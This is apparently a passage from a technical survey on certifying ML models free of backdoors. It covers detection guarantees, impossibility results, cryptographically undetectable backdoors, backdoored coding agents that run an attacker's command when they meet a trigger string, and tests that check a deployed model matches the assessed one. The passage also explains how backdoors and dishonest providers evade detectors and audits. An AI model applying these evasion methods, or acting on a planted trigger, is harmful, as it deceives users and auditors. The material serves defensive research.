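p = (1 + number of references scoring at least as high as the suspect) / (N + 1),

and the detector flags the suspect if p is at most α. If the suspect is clean and comes from the same source as the references, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. The probability of a false alarm is then at most α, whatever the score measures. A badly chosen score leads to more misses but not to more false alarms.

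With 19 references, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, so the detector cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 5%. Guaranteeing a rate of 1% requires at least 99 references, and with exactly 99, the detector flags a suspect only if it outscores all of them.

These rates are averages over all the sets of references the assessor could have drawn. The assessor has only one set, and if its highest score happens to be low, the false-alarm rate will be above average. With 99 independent references, the true false-alarm rate is above 1% for 37% of possible sets and above 3% for about 5% of them. To be 95% confident that the rate for their set is at most 1%, the assessor needs 299 references. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with the same confidence also takes 299 tests without a failure, because the calculation is the same if a clean suspect that outscores every reference is counted as a failure.

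| False-alarm rate | References needed on average | References needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The guarantee assumes that the references and a clean suspect are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the joint distribution of their scores. This assumption nearly holds for clean inputs from the same stream of users, but seldom for models. If the references are small networks that the assessor trained and the suspect is a large commercial one, a clean suspect may score higher because its developer used more data. References fine-tuned from a single base model are also unlikely to show how widely clean models vary.

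### CBD and its detection guarantee

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, applied this approach to whole image classifiers and added a condition under which detection is certain. The score rests on the idea that a reliable trigger surrounds itself with a region where the model predicts the attacker's target class. If the trigger is small, that region reaches close to ordinary images. CBD computes the score as follows:

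1. For each of the K classes, take one image that the model assigns to that class and make many copies with Gaussian noise.
2. Record the share of the copies that the model assigns to each class.
3. Average these shares over the K images. The largest average is the score.

In a clean model with four classes, noisy copies mostly stay in their own class, so each class receives about a quarter of the copies and the score is close to 0.25. If a backdoor moves 40% of the copies of the other three images into the target class, the score is (3 × 0.4 + 1)/4, or 0.55.

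The assessor trains the references, which are clean models with the suspect's architecture, on a small validation set, so they are not exchangeable with a suspect trained on far more data. Xiang and colleagues assume instead that the references tend to score higher than clean models trained on plenty of data, which makes false alarms less likely. They support this assumption with experiments and an analysis of simple classifiers. If clean suspects tended to score higher than the references, the bound would not hold.

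CBD's p-value also leaves out the 1 in the numerator. With 19 references and α at 5%, the detector flags a model that ranks first or second out of 20, so the guaranteed average false-alarm rate is 10%. In general, the bound on the false-alarm rate for a given set of references follows a Beta distribution with mean

(m + l + 1) / (N + 1), where l = ⌊α(N − m + 1)⌋

and m is the number of highest reference scores that the assessor discards as outliers. With 100 references, α at 5% and nothing discarded, the mean is 5.9%, and the rate is below 10.2% with 95% confidence. Discarding the top 20 scores lets CBD detect more backdoors but raises the mean to 24.8%. The observed rates were much lower, between 0% and 10% on four datasets, but an assessor who quotes the guarantee has to quote the larger figure.

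The detection condition uses the argument behind randomised smoothing. Let π be the smallest share of noisy copies that go to the target class when an image carries the trigger, and let Δ be the largest Euclidean length of the change the trigger makes. Removing the trigger moves the cloud of noisy copies by at most Δ, so at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ) of the copies still go to the target class. If this share is above the detection threshold s* for all K images, the average is above s* too, and CBD flags the model. Detection is therefore certain when

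Δ < σ · ( Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s*) ).

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3. A trigger that works on 95% of noisy copies meets the condition if it is shorter than 1.08, and one that works on 60% meets it only if it is shorter than 0.39. CBD might still detect a longer trigger, such as the white square of length 5.2 described earlier, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

An assessor cannot check whether an unknown trigger meets the condition. But apart from sampling error in the score, a pass establishes that the model contains no backdoor that meets the condition on the images used. This holds even if the attacker controlled all of training, but Xiang and colleagues exclude attacks with several triggers or target classes. They tested random patterns with a length of at most 0.75 that succeeded more than 90% of the time. The condition covered 98% of these attacks on CIFAR-10 and on a traffic-sign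 dataset, 84% on house numbers and 40% on TinyImageNet, which has more classes.

### Detectors for single inputs

Clean references are much cheaper when the detector judges inputs instead of models. In 2023, Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, proposed a filter that uses about 1,000 clean validation inputs to decide whether a new input carries a trigger. It sets the threshold so that the share of validation scores below it is

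1 − α + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of validation inputs and δ is the permitted probability that the true false-alarm rate exceeds α. With 1,000 inputs and δ at 5%, the square root is 4.3 percentage points, and the theorem covers only values of α above that. A 1% rate would take about 18,400 inputs, compared with 299 for the ranking method. The margin is so wide because it holds for every possible threshold at once, whereas the ranking method needs it for only one.

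The framework also includes a most powerful test, which catches more triggered inputs than any other test with the same false-alarm rate. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, it flags an input x when

P_backdoor(x) / P_clean(x)

exceeds a constant. Xian and colleagues show that under classical assumptions about learning, the most effective trigger is unique, so a single test of this form is the best one. But it requires both distributions, and a real defender has neither. Their practical filter replaces the ratio with a score based on the model's internal representation of the input. The false-alarm bound carries over if the scores remain independent and continuous, but the proof of maximum power does not. They state that nobody can prove a detection rate without some assumption about the backdoor data.

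**RPP.** A detector can also examine training examples before the final model exists. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, first train a preliminary model briefly on the suspect dataset. They then add noise to each image several times and measure how much the model's class probabilities change:

score = average over the noise of the largest change in any class probability.

A trigger overrides the rest of the image, so the model's predicted probabilities for poisoned images tend to change little when noise is added, and these images receive low scores. RPP flags any training image whose score is at or below a threshold set using clean calibration images. Lin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the false-alarm rate and a condition under which detection is guaranteed.

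False alarms do little harm here, since discarding 5% of a clean dataset of 50,000 images leaves 47,500 for training. The guarantee against misses is narrower because it assumes that the attacker can only poison data and that the preliminary model has already learned the trigger. The exchangeability assumption also needs checking, because the preliminary model has trained on the suspect images but not on the calibration images. If it has started to memorise its training data, clean training images may look unusually stable and cause extra false alarms.

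*SAFER* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the expected share of backdoored inputs among those that a filter accepts. The paper calls this the false acceptance rate. It differs from the miss rate, which is the share of backdoored inputs that the filter accepts. If 50 of 1,000 inputs carry a trigger and the filter accepts everything, the miss rate is 100% but the false acceptance rate is 5%. If a single triggered input would be a disaster, the operator needs a bound on the miss rate instead.

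SAFER needs no labelled examples of backdoored inputs because it judges inputs in batches, and the batch already contains the backdoored ones. Comparing the batch with a clean calibration set shows how many there are and where their scores lie:

1. Give each input a p-value. Clean inputs have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of them lie above 0.9. If 80 inputs in a batch of 1,000 do, the batch contains about 800 clean inputs.
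2. Estimate how common each score w is in the calibration set, ρ_c(w), and in the batch, ρ_mix(w). With π as the clean share from step 1, the probability that an input is clean is π · ρ_c(w) / ρ_mix(w).
3. Accept as many inputs as possible, starting with those most likely to be clean, while keeping the average probability of a backdoor among them at or below α.

Step 1 works only if no backdoored input has a p-value above 0.9. An attacker who knows the score could design a trigger that leaves the score's distribution unchanged. The batch would then look like 1,000 clean inputs. SAFER would accept all of them and estimate a false acceptance rate of zero, when the true rate was 20%.

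The guarantee is also asymptotic, so the rate can exceed α by an amount that shrinks as the calibration set and the batch grow. Even for the smoothest score distributions the theorem covers, this excess shrinks with about the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes roughly 16 times as much data.

### Why no detector can bound misses for every attack

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask what any detector could achieve. In their setup, a training set of N examples is equally likely to be clean or poisoned. Every example in a clean set comes from a distribution P₀, while each example in a poisoned set comes from the attacker's distribution P_b with probability γ and from P₀ otherwise. The detector must determine whether the set is clean or poisoned. Its error is the average of its false-alarm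 rate and its miss rate, which is 50% for random guessing.

They consider four detectors with increasing amounts of information:

- the trained model and some clean samples, as in a real assessment;
- the training data and some clean samples;
- the training data and the exact clean distribution P₀;
- the training data and both distributions, P₀ and P_b.

More information cannot make the best possible detector worse, so a limit on a well-informed detector also applies to a poorly informed one.

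Even with both distributions, the detector fails if they are too similar. Total variation distance, written TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example. The error is at least

1/2 − (γN/2) · TV(P₀, P_b),

where γN is the expected number of poisoned examples. With five expected poisoned examples and a distance of 0.1, every detector has an error of at least 25%. With ten, the bound falls to zero and no longer rules anything out.

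Many real backdoors are far easier to distinguish from clean data than this. Clean road data almost never include an image of a stop sign with a yellow square under the label "speed limit", so the distance is close to 1. For such attacks, the main obstacle is that the detector has no access to P_b.

The no-free-lunch theorem deals with this case. It gives the detector the training data and P₀, and it lets the attacker use any P_b at a distance of at least 1 − β from P₀, where β can be small. If the number of possible examples is infinite, no detector can guarantee an error below 50% for every such pair of distributions. If there are |X| possible examples, guaranteeing an error of at most α requires a training set of size

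N ≥ ln(2α)/2 + √( (ln 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1) · ln(1/(2α)) ).

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean examples are equally likely to take any of |X| values, and the attacker draws poisoned ones from a secret thousandth of those values. The distance between the two distributions is 0.999. But the detector doesn't know which thousandth the attacker chose, and every poisoned value can also occur in clean data. It can only detect the poisoning because values repeat sooner than they would in clean data, and by the birthday paradox, seeing a repeat takes about √(β|X|) examples.

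The table gives the minimum for an error of 10% with β at 0.001.

| Dataset | Minimum training set | Actual size |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | about 60 | 150 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | about 230,000 | 303 |
| Adult (census records) | about 3 billion | about 49,000 |
| MNIST | 10⁹⁴² | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10³⁶⁹⁷ | 50,000 |

A detector can still guarantee a false-alarm rate under the theorem. An average error of 50% means the false-alarm and miss rates add up to 100%, so a detector that keeps false alarms at 5% misses about 95% of cases under the attack it is worst at detecting. More clean samples do not help, because the theorem holds even for a detector that has the exact clean distribution.

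Its assumptions favour the attacker in ways that a real assessment may not. The detector has to work for every clean distribution, including ones that look nothing like photographs or text, and the poisoned examples do not have to install a working backdoor. Pichler and colleagues partly address the second point with a small example of 150 data points in two classes. The detector projects the data onto a fixed line and tests whether the result has the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the line replaces about half the points with shifted copies that carry the opposite label, leaving the projection's distribution unchanged. The classifier's decision boundary moves, but the test returns a p-value of 0.24 and raises no alarm.

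Detection is possible in principle when P₀ and P_b never produce the same example, because a detector with access to P₀ can look for examples that clean data could not contain. It is also possible when an example can take only a few values. With ten values, 10% poison and β at 0.001, about 26,500 training examples are enough to guarantee an error below 10%. For images and text, Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the attack or the data, though they accept that such detectors can succeed in specific scenarios.

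They also found that almost all published defences had been tested only on backdoored models, with no false-alarm rate for clean ones. A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, especially when backdoors are rare. In one test by Lin and colleagues, the detector SCALE-UP caught every poisoned image in an unbalanced set of digits but also flagged 84.3% of the clean images.

### Backdoors that stay hidden when the weights are public

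The no-free-lunch theorem shows that each detector performs badly in at least one case. Cryptographers have built backdoors that defeat all detectors at once, though only for certain models.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier. A dishonest trainer could sell customers advice on which digits of their application to change to get the loan approved. The paper's first construction, which works for any model, adds a component that reads part of the input as a digital signature and changes the output only if the signature is valid. Finding an input on which the altered and original models differ would mean forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. This hides the backdoor from an assessor who can only query the model, but someone with the weights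 might notice the extra component.

The second type of construction withstands inspection of the weights and the training data. It applies to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and to random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through fixed random waves and trains only what follows. The trainer runs the normal algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. No efficient algorithm can tell the result from a model trained without tampering, assuming that certain problems about lattices or hidden structures in random data are hard. An assessor with unlimited computing power might still find the difference.

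In work published at the machine learning conference ICML, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed even that possibility for a class of deep networks. The class has three conditions:

- The first layer is a matrix of random normal numbers that training never changes, and its number of outputs, m, is much smaller than its number of inputs, n.
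- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, so different inputs to them give different outputs. They cannot reduce the number of dimensions.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

The backdoor is a secret list z of n numbers, each +1 or −1. Adding z to any input leaves the model's output almost unchanged, so someone who has z could pass off an altered item as the original. Unlike the backdoors in traffic-sign detectors and language models, this one does not let the attacker choose an output.

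To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks z at random, then draws each row of the first-layer matrix from the usual normal distribution, conditioned on its product with z being almost zero. Untampered random matrices also have such lists, but finding one is as hard as the lattice problems used in post-quantum cryptography. The procedure is more likely to produce matrices with more such lists. Because nearly all large random matrices have a similar number of them, tampered matrices have almost the same distribution as untampered ones. The total variation distance between the distributions of the complete models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

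For any test, however much computing power it uses,

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV.

If the distance is 0.05, a test with a 5% false alarm rate misses at least 90% of backdoored models. The cryptographic assumption is needed only to prove that nobody else can find inputs that collide as closely, not to prove that the backdoor is undetectable.

The guarantee is weaker at practical sizes. In an experiment on small images of clothing, the first layer had 784 inputs and 256 outputs, so √(m/n) was 0.57. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance for such sizes to future work. They also identify one efficient test, which checks whether the sum of the squared matrix entries is slightly too small. At this matrix size, it would catch only about 11% of backdoored models at a 5% false-alarm rate.

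In further experiments on a single layer with 100 inputs, the planted list gave an output 200 to 400 million times closer to zero than the best alternative that three search algorithms found. A backdoor this strong is statistically detectable, because a matrix without a backdoor would almost never have such a good solution. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still miss it.

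Most deployed models are not in this class. An image classifier usually ends by reducing many values to a few class scores, which breaks the second condition, and language models normally have a trained first layer. The result therefore does not establish that undetectable backdoors exist in such models, but it does prove that inspecting all the weights is not always enough to detect a backdoor, even in principle.

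Both backdoor constructions that go undetected when the weights are inspected depend on the trainer controlling the random numbers used in training. A customer can block this kind of tampering by supplying those numbers or obtaining proof that the trainer drew them honestly, but this requires checking the training process as well as the finished model.

### Detection when the attacker is limited

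Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, identify conditions under which detection provably works. They give the defender a particular input and ask whether it triggers a backdoor, as in the following game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class of functions.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
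3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The main restriction on the attacker is that the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender would have no way to distinguish them.

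The defence labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, trains a simple learner on them, and predicts the label of the input being checked. It repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the function's output. Each sample must be large enough to train the learner but small enough that it is unlikely to include altered inputs.

Whether such a sample size exists depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of labels. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable probability of a correct answer is

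max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(d · ε) ),

where Θ hides a constant factor. For a class with d = 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, d · ε is 0.001 and detection is almost certain. If the backdoor affects one input in a thousand, the theorem may allow nothing better than guessing. A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to detect at runtime, although it is harder to find by random testing.

This result assumes unlimited computing power. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, an efficient defence exists. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes circuits whose workings are hidden by encryption-like methods. For decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. These results do not show whether an efficient defence exists for the networks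 that developers train in practice.

Another option is to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this is possible when the true labels have enough mathematical structure. For example, if the correct function is linear, its value at x equals its value at x + r minus its value at r, for any r. A user can pick r at random and query the model at x + r and r instead of x, so a trigger in x does not reach the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, each answer is right at least 98% of the time, and repeating the process with new values of r reduces errors further. This method can't yet be used for tasks such as recognising stop signs or answering questions, because no such formula is known for them.

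A common reply to the impossibility results is that real attackers have less freedom than the proofs allow. This is persuasive when the attacker can only add documents to a training corpus, because such an attacker does not choose the random numbers used in the cryptographic constructions. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves expect that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable. The reply is much weaker when the attacker is a supplier who trains the model and delivers only the weights.

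An assessor also cannot assume that the attacker is unaware of the detector. Pichler and colleagues argue that any evaluation should give the attacker the advantage, since an attacker can adapt to a published defence but the defence cannot then adapt to the new attack. A claimed miss rate should therefore be based on limits that the assessor can document, such as who had access to the data, the training code and the random numbers.

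## Checking that the deployed model is the one that was assessed

An assessment covers one model, but users may receive a different one. A provider may compress the weights to save money, an update may replace them, or an attacker may edit the file before launch. Detecting these changes is a separate problem from establishing that the assessed model was clean, for which evaluators use attack tests, certificates and backdoor scanners. If the assessed model had a backdoor and is deployed unchanged, comparing the two models will not reveal it.

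### Two ways to plant a backdoor in a checkpoint

A checkpoint is the file, or set of files, that stores a model's weights. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 account for Microsoft, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured such an attack in *Kerkoporta*, which shares three authors with *Trained to betray*. They fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on recorded coding sessions, some of which were poisoned. The trigger was a string that the agent might come across in a file during an ordinary task.

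The smaller model issued the attacker's command in up to 96.2% of the runs in which its input contained the trigger. Fine-tuning cut its score on a set of agent tasks from 31.0% to 24.1%, but 12 steps of reinforcement learning then raised it to 35.6%. A customer comparing scores would therefore have preferred the backdoored model to the original.

Other Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor without any poisoned data. Their method, Lazarus, edits a few neurons that rarely activate so that a trigger makes the model output a command. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored by Editing Fewer* (2026), they edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the last feed-forward layer of an 8-billion-parameter model. The model then produced the command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none of the sessions they checked without it.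 Anyone who can change the checkpoint before deployment could do this, including an insider or someone with a stolen account. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

### Hashes and signatures

An assessor who has access to the files can detect an edit like this with a cryptographic hash. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different number. The assessor records the hash, and the operator recomputes it when loading the model.

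An outsider would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find a different file with the same hash. A dishonest supplier could try to prepare two files with the same hash in advance, a clean one for the assessor and a backdoored one for customers, but this would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is far beyond any computer. The miss rate is therefore zero for practical purposes. But false alarms are common, because converting the weights to another format or a lower precision also changes the hash. The assessor then has to repeat the conversion and compare the results, or assess the converted model.

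The list of hashes should include the tool definitions, system prompt, chat template, tokeniser, settings and serving software as well as the weights. Syros and colleagues trained versions of their models to respond to the trigger only if the agent software offered a particular scheduling tool. The larger model issued the attacker's command in 95.0% of runs with the tool and in none without it. An operator who added that tool after the assessment would activate the backdoor, but the hashes of the weights would still match.

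The check also has to examine what the machine actually loads. In September 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in four major coding agents, which Trent (2026) describes in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*. The agents requested a plugin version by its recorded hash but never verified that the code they received matched that hash.

A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the files. The supplier lists the hash of every file and signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. This protects against a tampered download, but not against an attacker with access to the signing system. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes an attack in June 2026 in which attackers used hijacked publishing credentials to release malicious software packages with valid integrity signatures.

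### Comparing a checkpoint with its base model

If a supplier says that a checkpoint is a fine-tuned version of a public model, an assessor can subtract the public model's weights from the checkpoint's. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft recommends doing this before deployment and after every update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas implanted neurons tend to show up as large changes to a few weight vectors. Microsoft's researchers found that advanced AI agents could spot such edits, but needed the original weights to do so reliably.

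This comparison suits Lazarus better than it suits poisoned fine-tuning. Syros and colleagues planted their backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning, so broad changes to the weights would not be evidence that a checkpoint is clean. They write that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint has no backdoor.

### Records and proofs of training

A signed record of training lists the datasets, code, settings and random seeds, with a hash for each file. An assessor can use it to inspect the data and confirm that nobody has replaced any of the files since the supplier signed the record. Inspection is more likely to find poisoned data when there is more of it. Syros and colleagues used about 1,200 poisoned sessions and 2,400 clean ones in their strongest attacks, and paired each poisoned session with a clean counterpart. At least a quarter of the records were therefore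 poisoned, and a reviewer who read 11 at random would have a 96% chance of seeing a poisoned one. If only one document in a million is poisoned, a reviewer would have to read about 3 million to have a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would still have to recognise it.

The supplier could also leave the poisoned data out of the record. A proof of training is meant to prevent this by showing that the recorded data and code produced the weights. In the simplest version, the trainer saves checkpoints, and a verifier re-runs some of the segments between them. If the trainer tampered with one of 1,000 segments, re-running 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires re-running 950. Large training runs seldom repeat exactly, so the verifier also has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest trainer may be able to hide changes within that tolerance.

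Cryptographic proofs avoid re-running the computation, but they are slow to produce even for a single prediction. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove one output of a small image classifier, and conclude that such methods scale too poorly for large language models. A proof of a whole training run would have to cover a vast number of such computations and every update to the weights.

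Even a perfect proof would show only that training followed the record. In the pretraining experiment by Hu and colleagues, only the first training corpus contained poisoned documents. A valid proof of the later stages would not reveal the backdoor, and a proof of the whole run would treat the poisoned documents like any other training data.

### Hardware attestation

Hashing a file does not establish that a remote service is using it. Hardware attestation can provide this link. A processor with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read or alter, works as follows:

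1. The processor hashes the software and model as it loads them into the protected area.
2. The user sends a fresh random number, so that the provider cannot replay an old report.
3. The processor signs the hashes and the random number with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The user verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those in the assessment.

The report must also include the encryption key for the user's connection. Otherwise the provider could attest one machine and send the user's requests to another. The user has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the signing key, even though the provider usually has the processor in its physical possession. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 paper on model substitution, describes trusted hardware as a path to provable integrity that depends on providers adopting it.

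### Testing whether two models give the same answers

Without attestation, a user who can only send queries has to compare the deployed model's answers with those of the assessed model. The same model can answer one prompt in different ways, so Gao and colleagues use a two-sample test. They collect completions from the original weights and from the provider's service, and test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

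Their measure of similarity between two completions is the share of positions at which they have the same token:

k(y, y′) = (1/L) · Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ},

where L is the maximum length and the test pads shorter completions. If y and y′ are reference completions of a prompt and z and z′ are the service's completions of the same prompt, the statistic estimates

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 · E[k(y, z)].

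This is the maximum mean discrepancy, a squared distance between distributions that is zero when they are identical. Suppose two completions from the reference model agree at 24% of positions on average, as do two from the service, but one from each agree at 20%. The distance is then 0.24 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.08.

If the two models are the same, the labels "reference" and "service" are arbitrary, so the test pools the completions, reassigns the labels at random and recomputes the distance many times. It then calculates the p-value from the rank of the observed distance among the recomputed ones, using the same formula as a conformal p-value. This controls the false-alarm rate whatever the model's true distribution.

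Power, the probability of detecting a real difference, depends on the kind of change. Gao and colleagues compared samples of 250 completions from each side, about ten for each of 25 prompts, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The prompts asked the model to continue Wikipedia passages.

| Difference from the reference model | Power |
|---|---|
| Quantised (stored at lower precision) or watermarked | 77.4% (median) |
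| Fine-tuned for 42 steps | above 50% |
| Llama-3.1 8B instead of Llama-3.1 70B | 75% |
| Model from a different family | 100% |

Power was much lower against 16-bit weights, the mildest reduction in precision. The measure also compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. If one model writes "red car" and "blue bike" equally often, and another writes "red bike" and "blue car" equally often, the distance between them is zero. Some kernels can distinguish any two distributions, but they needed more samples to detect the changes in these experiments.

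Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints through which nine companies offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and flagged 11 (35%). They flagged an endpoint only if its completions differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights in at least half of ten repeated tests. Each round of testing had at most a 1% overall chance of a false alarm for each endpoint, so this rule would flag at most 2% of faithful endpoints. That is fewer than one of the 31 on average, so chance does not explain the result. One endpoint's answers differed from those of the Llama model it advertised about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

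A flag shows that the output differs but doesn't identify the cause. Quantisation, a software error or a substituted model can each cause a flag. The 20 endpoints that passed may not be faithful either, because requiring a difference from both references reduces the test's power.

*Real Money, Fake Models*, a 2026 audit of unofficial resellers of commercial models, applied the test to eight model configurations from three resellers, using the official services as the reference. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official ones at the 5% level on a mathematics benchmark and a science benchmark. According to the audit, passing the test does not prove that a reseller is serving the official model, because the result applies only to the samples tested.

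### Providers who try to avoid detection

A dishonest provider can recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model. Test prompts should therefore resemble ordinary traffic and come from ordinary accounts. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* also considers randomised substitution, in which the provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. If the cheaper model answers a share q of requests, the mean features of the service's output move by a share q of the distance between the two models. Since MMD is a squared distance,

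MMD(mixture) = q² · MMD(full substitution).

If a different model answers 10% of requests, the signal falls to 1% of its original size. Random variation in the statistic is roughly inversely proportional to the number of completions, so the test needs about 100 times as many completions for the same power, or 25,000 instead of 250.

### Tests based on ranks and log probabilities

Later tests extract more information from each answer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a method that requires running the authentic model locally. The assessor uses that model to score the service's answer to a prompt, then ranks the score among those of the authentic model's own answers. If the service runs the same model, the ranks over many prompts are spread evenly. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard way to check this. At the 5% level, it rejects an even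 spread if the cumulative share of ranks departs from it anywhere by more than about 13.6 percentage points with 100 prompts, or 4.3 points with 1,000.

The rank-based test outperformed existing methods against several kinds of substitution. Its developers have not tested it against a provider who knows the method and could reroute the prompts likely to produce unusual ranks. The test also requires the model's weights, so assessors cannot use it on closed models.

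Some services return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities from which the model draws its tokens. Comparing these can detect much smaller changes than comparing the tokens themselves. Suppose an update raises the probability of one token from 50% to 51%. Detecting this by counting tokens takes about 39,000 answers from each version, for 80% power at the 5% significance level. The log probability rises from −0.693 to −0.673, and a few queries can detect this if the value varies by less than 0.02 between repeated queries.

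The log probabilities a model returns for the same input can vary slightly from one request to the next. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses simple statistics to allow for this noise and detects changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, at a fraction of the cost of two earlier methods. Many services do not return log probabilities, and a dishonest provider could withhold or falsify them. The method is therefore best at detecting updates that a provider has not disclosed but is not trying to hide.

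### Why a rare trigger escapes these tests

Quantisation and substitution shift the probabilities of many answers a little, and a two-sample test adds up those shifts. A careful backdoor changes only the answers to prompts that contain its trigger. Let τ be the probability that a test prompt activates the backdoor, and suppose the model otherwise behaves exactly like the clean reference. With n prompts and a false-alarm rate of α, the power of any test based on the answers is at most

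α + 1 − (1 − τ)ⁿ ≤ α + nτ.

The extra term is the probability that at least one prompt activates the backdoor. If none does, the two sets of answers have identical distributions, including any log probabilities. For the three-token trigger described earlier, 250 random prompts of 1,000 tokens each would raise the power by only 0.0000002 percentage points above 5%. Even if one test prompt in a million contained the trigger, reaching 80% power would take at least 750,000 prompts.

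Real backdoors can also change a model's behavior when the trigger is absent. In one setup, according to The Hacker News, a Lazarus model produced the attacker's command in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger. A sample of 250 such sessions would have a 30% chance of containing the command. An assessor reading the answers might notice it even if the overall distance barely changed. The edit also lowered the Qwen model's pass rate on a set of agent tasks from 46.59% to 42.05%. Reliably detecting a drop of that size would take about 1,900 tasks per version if the two versions were tested on separate tasks.

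Poisoned fine-tuning can be easier to detect, since Gao and colleagues could often detect even brief fine-tuning on harmless data. But if a supplier openly sells a fine-tuned model, customers already know that it differs from the base model, so detecting a difference doesn't show that it was poisoned. And if the assessor unknowingly used the backdoored model as the reference, the test would find no difference even on prompts containing the trigger.

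### Monitoring a model over time

A provider can change the model the day after a successful check, so the assessor has to keep testing. If the tests are independent, a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of raising at least one false alarm within 30 days. Lowering the daily rate to 0.17% keeps that chance below 5%. For monitoring with no end date, the assessor could use a significance level of 0.05 · 6/(π²t²) on day t, because these levels add up to 5% over an infinite number of days. By day 30 the level is 0.0034%, and a permutation test would need about 30,000 shuffles to reach it.

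Sequential tests accumulate evidence instead of judging each day separately. One version converts each day's p-value into an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the model has not changed:

eₜ = 1 / (2√pₜ).

The assessor multiplies the e-values and raises an alarm when the product reaches 20. If the deployed model is the one that was assessed, the product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one euro and bets everything on each round of a fair game. The gambler's probability of ever reaching 20 euros is at most 1/20, by Ville's inequality (1939). The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, however often the assessor checks the product and whenever the monitoring stops.

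A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, so two such days in a row raise the product from 1 to 25 and trigger an alarm. A p-value of 0.5 gives 0.71, so uneventful days reduce the product. After 100 days without a change, the product has typically fallen to about 4 billionths. If the provider then swaps the model and every daily p-value is 0.001, the alarm takes nine days to trigger, compared with two days if the swap happens at the start.

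To avoid this delay, the assessor can use a running total that gives each day a fresh start:

Rₜ = (Rₜ₋₁ + 1) · eₜ, with R₀ = 0.

If the model has not changed, R grows by at most 1 a day on average, so with an alarm threshold of 1,000 the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,000 days. The swap in the example now triggers an alarm within three days, no matter when it happens. However, the guarantee is weaker, because false alarms will occur if the monitoring goes on long enough.

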